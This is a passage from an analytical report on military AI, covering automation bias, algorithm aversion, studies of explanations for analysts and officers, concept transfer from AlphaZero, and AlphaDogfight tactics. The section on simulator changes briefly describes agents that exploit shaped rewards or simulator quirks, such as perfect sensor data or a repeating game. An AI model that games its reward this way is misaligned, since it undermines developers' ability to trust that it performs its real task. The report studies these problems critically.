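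The crew in Kuwait had believed a wrong classification, but in the Hornet's case the people in charge misunderstood what the automation would do next. In *Army of None* (2018), Paul Scharre, a former Pentagon official, recounts that the screens showed a ballistic missile that did not exist. An officer ordered the crew to make the launchers ready but did not order them to fire. The battery was in automatic mode, so it fired as soon as the launchers were ready.

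In 2005 a task force of the Defense Science Board, which advises the Pentagon, reported that the Patriot system's largely automatic operation suited heavy missile attacks. But in Iraq, the coalition flew about 41,000 sorties and the Patriots faced only nine ballistic missiles. Software that mistook one in a thousand of those flights for a missile would have raised about 41 false alarms, compared with nine real attacks. A crew that knew this would have had good reason to doubt an alarm, even if the system had seemed reliable in exercises. The task force called for better identification of friendly aircraft and for more operator involvement and control, which would require new software, displays and training.

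Patriot used rule-based software, not deep learning. Engineers could read the rule that misidentified the Tornado, and it could have been explained faithfully in one short sentence: "The object is descending and has not replied." A crew that knew how often friendly transponders fail might have hesitated after reading that. But the rules did not help people who had never learned when those rules were wrong, so replacing a neural network with a readable model would not by itself give operators what they need.

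### Trust, reliance and correct reliance

The crew that fired on the Tornado is a standard example of automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's output without enough checking. The opposite is algorithm aversion, the tendency to reject a machine's advice even when it is good. *What is Human in Judgment?* (Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin, 2026) illustrates the harm this can do with the US cruiser Vincennes, which shot down an Iranian airliner with 290 people on board in 1988. According to the paper, the ship's Aegis combat system correctly identified the aircraft as civilian, and the crew, under extreme stress, rejected that identification. The US Navy's investigation supports the slightly narrower claim that the recorded data showed the airliner climbing and transmitting a civilian code, while some of the crew reported that it was descending.

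Studies of the two errors often measure different things under similar names. Trust is an attitude, which researchers usually measure by asking people. Reliance is behaviour, meaning how far people follow the advice they get. Correct reliance means following advice when it is right and rejecting it when it is wrong. The invented figures below show how much reliance and correct reliance can differ. Three officers each receive 100 yes-or-no recommendations, of which 80 are right.

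| | Right advice accepted (of 80) | Wrong advice accepted (of 20) | Reliance | Correct decisions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Officer A | 78 | 2 | 80% | 96 |
| Officer B | 64 | 16 | 80% | 68 |
| Officer C | 80 | 20 | 100% | 80 |

Officers A and B rely on the system equally, but only A can tell good advice from bad. B rejects a fifth of the advice more or less at random. An explanation that merely persuaded B to accept all of it, as C does, would raise B's score from 68 to 80 without improving B's understanding. If the system then got worse, B's score would fall too. To find out whether an explanation has made someone better at telling good advice from bad, researchers need cases in which they know the right answer and the machine is sometimes wrong.

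### Analysts who received an invented explanation

*The Devil You Don't Know* (Stephen Hood, 2023) used such cases. Hood worked at the National Geospatial-Intelligence Agency, which analyses satellite imagery for the US government. He recruited 75 professionals with an average of about eight years' experience in imagery analysis, whereas most of DARPA's experiments used students and gamers. Each participant had to count the four-door saloon cars in four blurry satellite images, which also showed similar-looking hatchbacks and two-door cars. Two analysts had worked out the correct counts beforehand, agreeing on 92% of their judgements and settling the rest by discussion.

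Hood told the participants that an AI agent had done the same task with six algorithms. One group saw only the agent's preferred count. The other saw a large table with a column for each algorithm, showing how much weight the algorithm gave to features such as a vehicle's length or shadow, and two scores for how well it fitted the data. They had learned that the lowest scores marked the best algorithm. In the sample, the six algorithms counted 7, 4, 26, 8, 6 and 24 cars, and the one that counted 4 had the lowest scores.

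Among the 47 people who finished, those who saw the table gave counts that were off by 3.94 on average, against 6.06 for those who saw a bare number (p = .03). Given the margins of error Hood reports, the true difference could plausibly be between about 0.3 and 3.9. Hood measured reliance by how far each person's answer was from the agent's, and found no significant difference between the groups (p = .26).

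Unknown to the participants, Hood had used no algorithms and had made up both the advice and the table. Hood drew each recommendation at random from a range centred on the correct count, so the advice was right on average across many people but a poor guide for any one of them. The table was plausible but described no real model, so the gain in accuracy cannot have come from understanding how a model worked.

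Hood infers that people worked harder, since they became more accurate without following the advice more closely. That may be right, although the measures of engagement did not differ between the two groups. Another possibility is that six algorithms with counts ranging from 4 to 26 made the tool look unreliable, so people took more care over their own count. In both cases the explanation would have helped by prompting analysts to look at the image again. That could be useful, but a developer could achieve it more simply, for example by asking analysts to enter their own count before they see the machine's.

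In a second experiment, 124 current and former business analysts and editors at the agency counted spelling and grammar mistakes in short texts. Half could choose between the bare and the detailed format, and Hood assigned the rest to one or the other. Of those given a choice, 68% took the bare format. People without a choice again made fewer errors with the detailed format, while people with a choice did about equally well with either. Hood concludes that letting analysts choose may matter more than giving them a fuller explanation.

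The dropout rate makes this hard to accept as it stands. In the group with a choice, 89% completed the task, compared with 45% of the group without one. Hood reasonably takes this as a sign that choice made people more engaged. But it also means that the accuracy figure for the group without a choice covers fewer than half its members, and those who stayed may have been unusually patient or good at the task.

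There is also a mistake in the reported results. Hood gives the same averages, 3.30 for the detailed format and 3.90 for the bare one, both for errors and for how much people said they had relied on the AI. Hood's test statistics show which is more likely to be right. For a comparison of two averages, the statistic $F$ is roughly the squared difference divided by the sum of the squared margins of error, here 0.13 and 0.12:

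$$F \approx \frac{(3.90 - 3.30)^2}{0.13^2 + 0.12^2} \approx 11.5$$

Hood reports an $F$ of 11.24 for self-reported reliance and 7.45 for errors. The averages almost certainly belong to self-reported reliance, and the size of the gain in accuracy is unknown. The same calculation for the satellite image experiment gives an $F$ of 5.6, close to the reported 5.37, so its figures look consistent.

Hood's summary is also unreliable on what people thought of the agent. Hood writes that participants reported relying more on the AI when its advice was more explainable. But in both experiments, people who saw the bare format reported more reliance, although the difference for the satellite images fell just short of significance (p = .06). Hood first reports that the detailed format made people dislike the agent less, then writes that they disliked the detailed format. The accuracy result for the satellite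 images deserves the most weight in the study, and the claims about how people felt need to be tested in a new experiment.

Hood ran two further experiments, with 103 and 157 online workers, on whether the wording of advice affects reliance. Participants played film executives and decided from a poster whether to produce a film. An agent advised them either in words ("likely") or with a percentage, and for some the style changed between practice and the real task. Participants whom the experiment had led to feel inexpert accepted more of the agent's advice after the style changed, although Hood had expected people to take the change for an error and trust the agent less. The result was borderline in the first experiment, but the second repeated the pattern. If this holds for analysts, a software update that changes only how a system presents its advice could make newer staff rely on it more,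 even though the advice is no better.

### Israeli personnel and recommended strikes

*Black Box Warfare*, by Ryan Shandler, Michael Gross and Yahli Shereshevsky, is the only one of the three studies of military personnel published in 2026 that tested explanations. It appeared in the Journal of Conflict Resolution in July. The researchers rebuilt the interface and functions of a decision support system that a military uses for targeting, and ran two experiments with a total of 2,015 Israeli military personnel. The University of Haifa's *The Use of Military AI Tools vs. “Traditional” Decision-Making in Targeting Processes* describes the plan to show participants intelligence about a target, supplied by either an AI system or human analysts. The researchers made no firm prediction about whether participants would defer to the machine because it seemed objective, or prefer people because of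 the machine's limits and doubts about who would answer for its errors.

Shereshevsky (2026), in *The Effect of Military AI on Contemporary Battlefields*, reports that participants were more willing to approve a strike when the information came from human intelligence officers than when it came from AI, especially if the strike would cause a lot of collateral damage. The gap disappeared when participants received more detailed information. The abstract, which Schneier (2026) reproduces in *AI for Military Support*, adds that explainable AI features led people to evaluate the recommendations more thoughtfully. Neither account gives the size of the effects, so it is unclear how many decisions changed because of the information's source.

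Shereshevsky writes that there was no evidence of automation bias in this setting, but stresses that this is a single study with clear limitations. The result is a useful correction to legal writing that assumes automation bias. But officers who approve fewer strikes on a machine's advice than on a person's may still approve too many in both cases. Suppose that 60 of 100 recommended strikes are sound, and that officers approve 80 when a person recommends them and 70 when a machine does. The officers would seem averse to the machine's advice, but at least ten of the strikes they approved on it would be unsound.

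Calling this preference "aversion" also implies that the machine's advice deserved as much confidence as the human officers'. If participants had reason to think the human intelligence was better, preferring it was good judgement, and caution makes most sense when many civilians could die. To settle this, the researchers would need to know which strikes were right. Participants' willingness to approve a strike shows how much they relied on the advice, and comparing the two sources shows which they relied on more. Judging whether they relied on it correctly requires a standard that a legal judgement about collateral damage does not easily provide.

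The same difficulty affects the result on explanations, since extra approvals help only if the strikes are sound. The reported improvement in how thoughtfully people evaluated the advice is encouraging, because it suggests that the explanations did more than persuade. It is also unclear what the detail explained, since the abstract that Schneier quotes calls it "explainable AI" and Shereshevsky calls it more detailed information. Information about a target, such as its location or the reports behind it, can help an officer judge whether to strike without showing how the software weighed it. Such information may well be more useful to a commander than an explanation of the software's reasoning.

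Press reports on Israel's campaign in Gaza suggested that officers trusted machine advice too much rather than too little, approving targets from a system called Lavender within seconds. Kahn and colleagues think this early reporting was probably wrong, and attribute the army's use of Lavender to the confidence levels its commanders had chosen to accept. If they are right, experiments on individuals could miss much of the problem, because an officer who follows a rule to accept everything above a certain score may have no bias, even though the rule puts more trust in the machine than it deserves. The Patriot crews' training worked in a similar way.

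The the volume of machine advice also affects how closely officers can check explanations. To illustrate how AI changes targeting, Shereshevsky compares a human process that finds a hundred targets in a year with a system that produces fifty in a day. An officer who spent five minutes checking the explanation for each target would need more than four hours for fifty. An experiment in which people consider a few scenarios at their own pace may therefore test explanations under better conditions than a headquarters would have.

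### What senior officers trust on paper

Lushenko (2026), in *AI, trust, and the war room*, surveyed officers at the US Army and Naval War Colleges, which prepare experienced officers for senior posts. The October 2023 survey measured only trust. Each officer read nine descriptions of a new AI-enabled technology that the US Army was using in a large war, and rated their trust in it from 1 (strong distrust) to 5 (strong trust). The descriptions varied at random in nine respects, including precision, autonomy, civilian deaths and regulation, but not in whether the system could explain itself.

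Because the features varied independently, Lushenko could estimate how much each one changed the average rating. The table shows some of the results, after Lushenko converted the ratings to a scale from 0 to 1.

| Change in the description | Change in trust |
|---|---|
| Civilian deaths: from 0–2 to the highest level | −0.31 |
| Precision: from moderate to maximum | +0.11 |
| Regulation: from none to international | +0.09 |
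| Control: from shared with a human to fully autonomous | −0.09 |
| Purpose: from strikes to intelligence collection | +0.07 |
| Contribution to the mission: from medium to high | +0.05 |

On the original five-point scale, 0.31 is about one and a quarter points and 0.11 is a little under half a point. Whether the technology operated on the ground, in the air or in space made no clear difference, nor did which other countries had adopted it. Several officers explained their ratings in writing. One wanted accuracy above 95% from strike systems that had no human to hold accountable.

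Lushenko defines trust as the decision to use a technology because one expects it to perform reliably, but the officers' ratings also seem to reflect whether they approve of the results. A system that always kills a thousand civilians is perfectly predictable, so an officer who gives it a low rating is expressing disapproval of what it does. Even so, systems with the highest number of civilian deaths scored 0.47 on average, only just below the neutral midpoint of 0.5.

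Lushenko draws conclusions about trust in AI for strategic decisions, such as whether to escalate a crisis. But the survey described technology that forces use in a war, and it never put the officers in the position of receiving advice. Lushenko argues that officers judge AI by similar standards at every level, which may be true, but the survey did not test it. The survey does show that officers say they trust a system more when told it is more accurate. Operators in the field rarely have a reliable figure for the system's accuracy in the case in front of them, so they might need an explanation, but the survey cannot show whether they would use one well.

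### Cadets who could check the machine

Kahn and colleagues measured what people said about AI and what they did with its advice, but did not test explanations. In May 2025 they invited all 529 cadets on a compulsory course at West Point, the US Army's officer academy, and 236 took part. They compared the cadets with 702 members of the public from nine countries, all aged 25 or under and with some university education, who had done the same experiment in 2022.

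Participants had to decide whether an aircraft was friendly or hostile from the taper of its wings and the shape of its wing tips and tail. After five practice rounds with feedback, they did ten more, with seven or ten seconds for each aircraft and parts of it hidden. After answering, they usually received advice from either an AI algorithm or a human analyst and could change their answer. The researchers told them that the adviser's extensive testing and training for these conditions was either complete or still under way. The advice was right or wrong at random.

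Cadets changed their answer after 14% of the recommendations, and young members of the public did so after 23%. Whether the adviser was human or AI made little difference to the cadets, but they switched nearly twice as often when it had been extensively tested. The young members of the public responded to neither factor. The cadets' response was sensible, since a record of testing is better evidence of quality than whether the adviser is a machine. It also suggests that one sentence about a system's testing can affect reliance without any explanation of how the system reached its answer.

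Kahn and colleagues measured automation bias in the five easier rounds, in which people could check the aircraft for themselves. Cadets switched to a wrong answer on the AI's advice in 3.9% of all trials, including those in which the advice was right, and the public did so in 9.0%. When the researchers considered only wrong advice and adjusted for age, sex, skill in the practice rounds, and background and trust in AI, they estimated the rates at 8.3% for cadets and 18.2% for the public.

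The adjustment for skill matters because the cadets were much better at the task. They got 77% of the practice rounds right, compared with 52% for the public, who were barely better than chance. Someone who is guessing loses little by following advice. The difference between the groups remained after the adjustment, so the cadets' skill in the practice rounds does not seem to explain all of it.

The finding on algorithm aversion is weaker. Kahn and colleagues report that cadets rejected correct AI advice in 44.4% of trials and the public in 45.1%, and conclude that aversion was far more common than automation bias in both groups. They describe these as trials in which the AI contradicted the person's first answer. But the cadets' total of 516 trials is almost exactly the number expected if they had counted every easy round with AI advice. The 236 cadets each played five easy rounds, and about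 44% of those rounds came with AI advice, which makes 519.

The advice would have been right in about half of those 516 trials, or about 258. The researchers counted 229 cases of aversion among the cadets, which would mean that the cadets rejected correct advice about nine times out of ten. A simpler explanation is that in most of these cases the cadets had already given the right answer and had no reason to change it. If they did as well as they had in practice, that would account for about 200 of the 229 cases. Kahn and colleagues acknowledge that their measure cannot separate distrust of the AI from confidence in one's first answer. But if the count also includes people who agreed with the AI, it is not evidence that cadets are as averse to algorithms as the public, or that aversion is the more common error.

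The survey answers show why measuring trust is a poor substitute for measuring behaviour. On a combined scale from 0 to 1, the cadets' trust in AI averaged 0.61 and the public's 0.59, yet the cadets were less than half as likely to make a mistake by following its advice. The cadets were also more enthusiastic about AI's benefits and more worried about its dangers. More of them disagreed than agreed that AI is more accurate than people, while more of the public agreed than disagreed.

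Kahn and colleagues suggest that West Point's teaching on AI may explain the cadets' better judgement. The experiment did not test this, because it did not compare cadets before and after the teaching, or with cadets who had not been taught. The public sample also dated from 2022, before chatbots became widely familiar, and included people from countries as different as Sweden and China. The Defense One headline, *West Pointers can be trained to better evaluate, appreciate AI, study finds*, therefore overstates the study's findings. Horowitz told Defense One that the cadets' training is probably not typical of militaries at present.

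The Australian Army Research Centre describes experiments in which AI-generated inputs made no detectable difference to participants' decisions, apparently because participants were confident in what they could see for themselves. The researchers warn against assuming that the same would happen in battle. An operator who watches a radar track or a list of scores sees much less than someone who looks at the scene directly, and so may have little choice but to give the machine's advice some weight.

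The aircraft task would be a good way to test explanations on military personnel. The adviser could highlight the wing tip or tail it used to identify the aircraft, and a participant could check that feature against the guide. Since every easy aircraft has a known answer, researchers could count how often the highlighting helped people accept right advice and, separately, how often it helped them reject wrong advice. They could also highlight a random feature for some participants to see whether an explanation has to be faithful to help, which Hood's invented table leaves in doubt. The limit of seven or ten seconds would show whether people have time to use the explanation.

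## Learning tactics from chess and air combat programs

A program that learns by trial and error, without copying people, can find tactics that nobody has written down. One of FOI's four reasons for wanting explanations was that specialists could learn such tactics from a program and use them.

Players can learn some tactics by watching a strong program play. In 2016 DeepMind's AlphaGo beat Lee Sedol, one of the world's best Go players, four games to one, and Plaat (2026) writes in *Learning to Play* that human players now take inspiration from its games. But a game record shows only which moves the program chose in the positions that arose. A player who copies a surprising move without knowing why it worked cannot tell in which other positions it would be a mistake.

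The best evidence that people can learn more than this comes from chess. In *Bridging the human–AI knowledge gap through concept discovery and transfer in AlphaZero* (2025), Schut, Tomašev and colleagues extracted ideas from DeepMind's AlphaZero, which learned chess by playing against itself, and taught them to four grandmasters. Chess suits such a study because programs have long been stronger than any human player and researchers can count how often a person finds the program's move.

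### Finding a concept inside AlphaZero

To choose a move, AlphaZero first runs the position through a neural network, which proposes moves and estimates who is winning. A search then plays out the likely continuations. For each position, every layer of the network produces a list of numbers called activations. The researchers concentrated on two layers, one of which produces 16,384 activations.

Schut and colleagues represent a concept as a direction in this space, which is a list of weights, one for each activation. Multiplying each activation by its weight and adding up the results gives a score for how strongly the concept is present. Earlier work gives some support for using such a simple method in chess. McGrath, Kapishnikov and colleagues (2022), in *Acquisition of chess knowledge in AlphaZero*, found strong correspondences between human chess concepts and AlphaZero's activations, even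 though AlphaZero was trained without human games.

That earlier work started from concepts people already had. To find unfamiliar ones, Schut and colleagues compared the continuation that AlphaZero rated best with continuations that it rejected. If the program chose a line because the line increases something, that quantity should be higher along the chosen line than along the rejected one. The software therefore looks for the smallest set of weights $v$ that satisfies

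$$v \cdot z_t^{+} \;\ge\; v \cdot z_t^{-} \quad \text{for every step } t$$

where $z_t^{+}$ stands for the activations after $t$ moves of the chosen line and $z_t^{-}$ for those after $t$ moves of the rejected line. "Smallest" refers to the total size of the weights, ignoring their signs, which pushes most of them to zero. A list of nothing but zeros would satisfy the formula as printed, so a working version has to require the chosen line to score higher by some margin.

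Suppose a layer had only three activations, with values of (2, 5, 1) and then (3, 6, 1) along the chosen line, and (2, 3, 4) and then (3, 2, 5) along the rejected one. A weight of 1 on the second number would fit, since 5 is more than 3 and 6 is more than 2. A weight of −1 on the third number would also fit, and would mean that AlphaZero chose the line to keep that number low. To decide between such candidates, the researchers added rejected lines that branch off from the chosen line a move or more later. If one of these gave (3, 7, 5) at the second step, the first candidate would fail, because 6 is less than 7, and the second would still fit.

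The positions came from AlphaZero's own games. The researchers picked those in which two versions of the program, 75 rating points apart, preferred different moves. If a concept explains such a disagreement, the program probably learned it late in training, so it is unlikely to be elementary.

### Discarding most of what they found

Many of these directions describe familiar ideas or fit only a single position. Schut and colleagues first tested whether each concept could be taught to another program. They collected more positions in which the same direction separated the chosen line from a rejected one. They then took an earlier version of AlphaZero that agreed with the final version on the best move in fewer than 20% of these positions, trained it on some of them, and tested it on the rest.

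A weaker program would improve by studying almost anything a stronger one does, so the researchers also trained pupils on random positions from AlphaZero's games. Pupils that studied positions from one concept learned that concept faster than pupils that studied random positions. After 50 passes through a small set of examples, they reached a level that would have taken 10,000 to 250,000 rounds of training by self-play. This stage of the selection eliminated 97.6% of the concepts.

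The second filter tested for novelty. The researchers ran 17,184 positions from AlphaZero's games and as many from games between grandmasters through the network, and counted how many independent directions the activations covered. In the layer with 16,384 activations, AlphaZero's games covered 8,269 and the human games 7,857, a difference of about 5%. The researchers then tried to rebuild each concept from a limited number of the main directions in AlphaZero's games, and again from the same number in the human games. A concept passed if the AlphaZero version was closer to the original at every number they tried. This filter removed 27.1% of the remaining concepts, leaving about 17 of every 1,000 initial concepts.

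Schut and colleagues call a chess idea "novel" if it fits AlphaZero's games better than grandmasters' games, as AlphaZero's network represents both. A grandmaster could therefore already know a "novel" idea but avoid it because it is too hard to carry out under time pressure. The researchers chose this measure partly because any description of a chess idea in words will sound like something players already know.

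### Teaching four grandmasters

All four grandmasters had held world championship titles, and the group included the reigning champion. Each studied three or four concepts, with four puzzles per concept in each round. They first solved one set of puzzles without help, then saw the same puzzles with AlphaZero's preferred sequences of moves, and finally solved a new set based on the same concepts. Nobody told them which puzzles belonged together or what the concepts were.

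| Grandmaster | Puzzles solved before | Puzzles solved after |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 of 12 | 5 of 12 |
| 2 | 4 of 12 | 7 of 12 |
| 3 | 3 of 12 | 5 of 12 |
| 4 | 6 of 16 | 7 of 15 |
| All four | 13 of 52 | 24 of 51 |

Every player improved, and together they went from solving a quarter of the puzzles to nearly half. Almost half of the gain came from the one player who had solved none at the start. The players did better on eight of the 13 concepts, the same on three and worse on two.

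Schut and colleagues report an average gain of 0.85 puzzles per concept with a standard error, or margin of uncertainty, of 0.12. The margin looks too small. The changes are whole numbers that add up to 11 puzzles. With eight gains, three ties and two losses, they vary least if five gains are of two puzzles, three gains are of one, and both losses are of one. Even then the standard error is

$$\sqrt{\frac{15.7}{12 \times 13}} \approx 0.32$$

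where 15.7 is the sum of the squared differences from the average. The gain is still statistically significant with this margin. But chance would produce one this large about once in 50 experiments, whereas the published margin implies odds of one in tens of thousands.

A more serious weakness is the apparent lack of a control group for the grandmasters, whereas the program pupils were compared using random positions. Without a control group, we can't tell how much the grandmasters would have improved by studying any 12 of AlphaZero's surprising moves. Schut and colleagues acknowledge that the lessons may have primed the players to look for complicated, counter-intuitive moves in general. They think this is less likely with players this strong, who look for such moves anyway. That is reasonable, but a second group of strong players studying random positions would have settled the question.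 The researchers assigned puzzles to the first and last rounds at random, which prevents deliberate bias, but with only four puzzles per concept, one set could easily have been harder than the other. The study is therefore only a proof of concept, as the researchers themselves call it.

The grandmasters received examples selected using the direction in the network, and had to work out for themselves what the examples had in common. They never saw the direction itself, and nobody put the concept into words for them. Chess coaches already teach in a similar way, with sets of puzzles on a theme. This approach would also suit officers, who often learn from past battles and set problems, and it avoids the risk of a fluent but unfaithful description.

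### Why one of the ideas works

In one puzzle the grandmaster put a bishop on e3, a natural square for it. AlphaZero first moved the bishop to g5, which provoked Black into advancing a pawn to h6, and then moved it to e3. This seemingly pointless detour leaves Black's king more exposed. Several moves later White can give up the queen for a knight and a bishop, normally a bad trade, and come out ahead. Schut and colleagues add that without the pawn on h6, White would be lost.

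That last remark lets a player use the odd manoeuvre as a tactic, because it explains when the queen sacrifice works and when it loses the game. But the researchers supplied it by analysing the position, and they warn that their descriptions may not capture the whole concept. The grandmaster who studied this concept solved none of its four puzzles before the lesson and two of the four afterwards.

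An attribution method such as LIME would have had trouble finding the same reason. If it scored pieces by removing them, it might well rate the pawn on h6 as important. But removing the pawn shows what would happen if Black didn't have it, while the tactic depends on what would happen if the pawn had stayed on its original square. The same difficulty would arise in a war game. Deleting an enemy air defence battery shows how much the battery affects the program's evaluation, but the useful tactic might be to lure the battery into moving.

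Concepts may also be harder to recognise in the parts of a network that matter most. Lomasov, Goldfeder and colleagues (2025), in *Exploring Human-AI Conceptual Alignment through the Prism of Chess*, studied a different program that plays at grandmaster level. Its early layers encoded human concepts such as control of the centre with up to 85% accuracy. In the deeper layers, which account for its superior play, accuracy fell to between 50% and 65%. A search limited to concepts that already have names would therefore miss much of what makes the network strong, which is a good reason to search without labels, as Schut and colleagues did.

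### The head-on attacks in AlphaDogfight

In one air combat competition, a program fought in a way human pilots do not. For DARPA's AlphaDogfight Trials, eight teams trained programs to fly simulated F-16s in one-on-one gun fights. In the final in August 2020, an agent from Heron Systems, a Maryland company, faced "Banger", a graduate of the US Air Force's F-16 Weapons Instructor Course. *AlphaDogfight Trials* (DeMay, White and colleagues, 2022) reports that the agent won all five fights.

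Heron's agent flew straight at its opponent, fired as the two aircraft approached each other, and veered away at the last moment. The Center for Public Integrity's *Round One* (2020) reports that some of these passes came within 100 feet of a collision. Training rules normally forbid pilots to attack head-on or come within 500 feet of each other. These rules prevent accidents, but they also serve a purpose in combat, where a pilot who destroys an aircraft at very close range may fly into the debris and lose an engine.

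So pilots knew about the head-on attack and had reasons to avoid it. Whether they should reconsider depends on why it worked so well in the trials, and much of the answer lies in the simulator's rules. Pope, Ide and colleagues (2021), in *Hierarchical Reinforcement Learning for Air Combat at DARPA's AlphaDogfight Trials*, describe these rules from the viewpoint of Lockheed Martin's team, which came second. The simulator contained no bullets. An aircraft did damage whenever its opponent was between 500 and 3,000 feet away and inside a narrow cone, two degrees wide, in front of its nose. At a distance of $d$ feet, the damage per second was

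$$D = \frac{3000 - d}{2500}$$

which rises from zero at 3,000 feet to 1 at 500 feet. If two aircraft close at $v$ feet per second, and one keeps the other in its cone the whole way from 3,000 to 500 feet, the damage adds up to

$$\int_{500}^{3000} \frac{3000 - d}{2500} \cdot \frac{1}{v}\, \mathrm{d}d = \frac{1250}{v}$$

If full health is 1, a single head-on pass is fatal at a closing speed of 1,250 feet per second or less (about 740 knots, or 370 knots for each aircraft). The opponent does the same damage if it aims equally well, so the pass favours whichever side aims better.

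Heron's agent almost certainly relied on skill that human pilots lack. The simulator gave every agent the opponent's exact position, speed and attitude, without sensor error, and accepted new control inputs 50 times a second. DeMay and colleagues list this perfect information among the unrealistic features of the trials. Banger's headset displayed similar information, but a person still has to read it and move a stick. DIGIT, a technology news site, quotes a DARPA commentator on the agent's "superhuman aiming ability". A human pilot who copied the tactic would lack the skill that made it work, and would also face the debris.

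GTRI, the Georgia Tech research institute that entered one of the other agents, also points out that fighter pilots do not usually train in virtual reality, so the match might have gone differently in the air. Breaking Defense (2020) reported that DARPA officials cautioned more broadly during the broadcast that the trials had shown only that AI could handle a simple, Second World War-style one-on-one fight with forward guns.

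Lockheed Martin's agent also learned head-on attacks, and in its case the cause is documented. The team trained three separate flying policies. The reward for one, called Control Zone, depended partly on getting behind the opponent, where it cannot easily shoot back. For the other two, the Aggressive Shooter and the Conservative Shooter, the team replaced that part with a reward for pointing the nose at the opponent. Those two learned to attack from every side, including the front. Readers can understand why from the reward formulas alone, without examining the neural network. Heron's winning agent had its own design, which the company did not fully disclose, so this explanation may not apply to it.

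Heron studied its agent in a traditional way. According to Janes' *Heron Systems turns focus to small UAVs after DARPA AlphaDogfight Trials win*, the company replayed flight tracks in a viewing tool and held debriefings with a subcontractor to find performance problems. That served the developer's purpose, but a tactician watching a replay still has to guess why the agent turned when it did.

The trials were a preliminary to DARPA's Air Combat Evolution programme, which went on to fly AI on a real aircraft, a modified F-16 called the X-62A. On 2 May 2024 the Secretary of the Air Force rode in the cockpit while the AI flew. Johns Hopkins APL, which had built the AlphaDogfight simulator, helped to prepare the flight. The Air Force Research Laboratory's *USAF Test Pilot School and DARPA announce breakthrough in aerospace machine learning* describes the aircraft as part of a system for testing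 new AI behaviour quickly, first digitally and then in flight. The flight tests matter for learning tactics because a manoeuvre that depends on perfect information should stop working once real sensors supply the data. A successful flight with a passenger provides more evidence about safety and trust than about whether the AI's tactics are worth copying.

### Explaining an air combat agent

Several groups have tried to explain why such agents act as they do. In the BAE Systems-sponsored study *Explainability of AI-driven air combat agent*, Saldiran, Hasanzade and colleagues (2023) used reward decomposition, the Oregon State method that splits an agent's expected points by source. They grouped the sources under headings with a clear meaning and presented two cases in which the results could help people with and without a background in AI evaluate and debug an agent.

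The method would show a pilot why an agent attacks head-on, which a replay does not. Suppose the agent predicts a total of 70 points for attacking head-on, with 90 for hitting the opponent and −20 for being hit. For turning to get behind the opponent, it predicts 50, with 55 for hitting the opponent and −5 for being hit. The pilot can see that the head-on attack scores higher because the extra points for hitting the opponent outweigh the extra damage. A pilot who cannot aim as well as the agent has no reason to expect the 90 points. If that figure falls below 70 and the others stay the same, turning becomes the better choice.

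However, the method shows only what the programmers chose to reward or penalise. If they set no penalty for flying through debris, no bar for debris appears, and an agent that ignores the danger looks the same as one that has estimated it to be small. Pilots have to notice what is missing, so experienced pilots would probably learn more from the bars than beginners would.

A tactic covers a range of situations, so explaining a single decision is not enough to convey one. In *Towards global explainability of artificial intelligence agent tactics in close air combat* (2024), Saldiran, Hasanzade and colleagues therefore worked on explaining an agent's behaviour as a whole. They present the results as useful for debugging agents, which again serves developers, and for making better-informed tactical decisions. Establishing the tactical benefit would require testing pilots before and after they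 study the explanation, as Schut and colleagues did with grandmasters. The tests should also include opponents that behave differently from those in the lesson.

The problem gets harder with several aircraft on each side, because a good result may come from any one of them or from how they worked together. In *Explaining Strategic Decisions in Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning for Aerial Combat Tactics*, Selmonaj, Antonucci and colleagues (2025) review explanation methods for cooperating agents and adapt a range of them to simulated air combat. They see the lack of explainability as limiting the use of such agents in sensitive military settings.

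Kitware's *MIXTAPE*, a tool for studying groups of agents, tracks each type of reward through an episode, so users can see when the agents press on to an objective and when they stop to fight. It also draws an agent's behaviour as a diagram of states, with arrows for the events that move the agent from one to another. This is close to how a staff officer would write down a tactic. But the diagram, like the weighted sum in LIME, is a simplified model of the network, and anyone planning to train people to follow it would first need to know how often it correctly predicts what the agent does.

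Lockheed Martin's agent avoids part of this difficulty. A fourth network chooses one of the three flying policies ten times a second, and a log of its choices records exactly which policy was in control. Pope and colleagues could see from these choices that the agent used the policies in very different proportions against a copy of itself and against an opponent that moved at random. Each policy is still a black box, so the log explains a fight only at the level of "it switched to the Aggressive Shooter here". A pilot may still find that more useful than a map of the 12,288 neurons in each policy.

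### When the simulator or the opponent changes

Even a faithful explanation of a simulated tactic only describes what works in the simulator. DeMay and colleagues warn that when developers add extra rewards to guide an agent's learning, they often encourage behaviour that they did not intend or that goes against the spirit of the game. The agent that memorised its route through Amidar exploited the fact that the game repeated itself. An air combat agent could similarly rely on perfect sensors or the absence of debris. Explanations can help expose this reliance, but changing the simulator is a surer test. An attack that stops working once the developer adds a realistic error to the opponent's measured position is not a usable tactic for real aircraft.

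Pope and colleagues found that the same network, given the same inputs, produced slightly different outputs on different types of graphics processor. The differences were around one part in a million, but they built up over 50 control inputs a second and sometimes turned a win into a loss. The team solved the problem by training the agent with rounded numbers. A pilot would still learn very little from a fight that close, because an explanation of the winning move would apply equally well to the fight that the agent lost.

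Chess gives a clearer example of how narrow a program's skill can be. The program that Lomasov and colleagues studied has a rating of about 2,750 in ordinary chess, which is strong even for a grandmaster. It falls close to amateur level in Chess960, a variant in which the pieces move the same way but start on shuffled squares. A war could easily differ from a simulator as much as Chess960 differs from ordinary chess.

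Opponents change as well, often on purpose. Heron's agent could not learn during its match, but Banger could. After four defeats, he told the audience that the "standard things we do as fighter pilots are not working", the news site Verdict reports. In the fifth fight he used aggressive manoeuvres out of the plane of the attack and survived the first passes, although he still lost. Five fights are too few to show how far he could have got, but they suggest that the tactic worked partly because it was surprising. Lockheed Martin's results also varied with the opponent. Against the most aggressive opponents, its Conservative Shooter averaged 28 wins and its Aggressive Shooter 19, but against the most defensive opponents both averaged 22.

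AlphaZero seems less exposed to this problem because it looks for the best move whoever is playing. Schut and colleagues note that human players, by contrast, may exploit an opponent's tiredness or shortage of time. A commander might therefore learn less from a program like AlphaZero, since wearing the enemy down is a large part of war.

A program that far surpasses human players can still have weaknesses that a person can exploit. In 2023 Kellin Pelrine, a strong amateur Go player, beat KataGo, one of the best Go programs, in 14 of 15 games without a computer's help during play. He slowly built a large loop of stones around one of the program's groups while playing elsewhere to distract it. Human players would normally see the danger, but KataGo did not respond until it was too late. A tactician who asked such a program which groups were safe would have received a wrong answer, even if the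 explanation was perfectly faithful to the program's reasoning.

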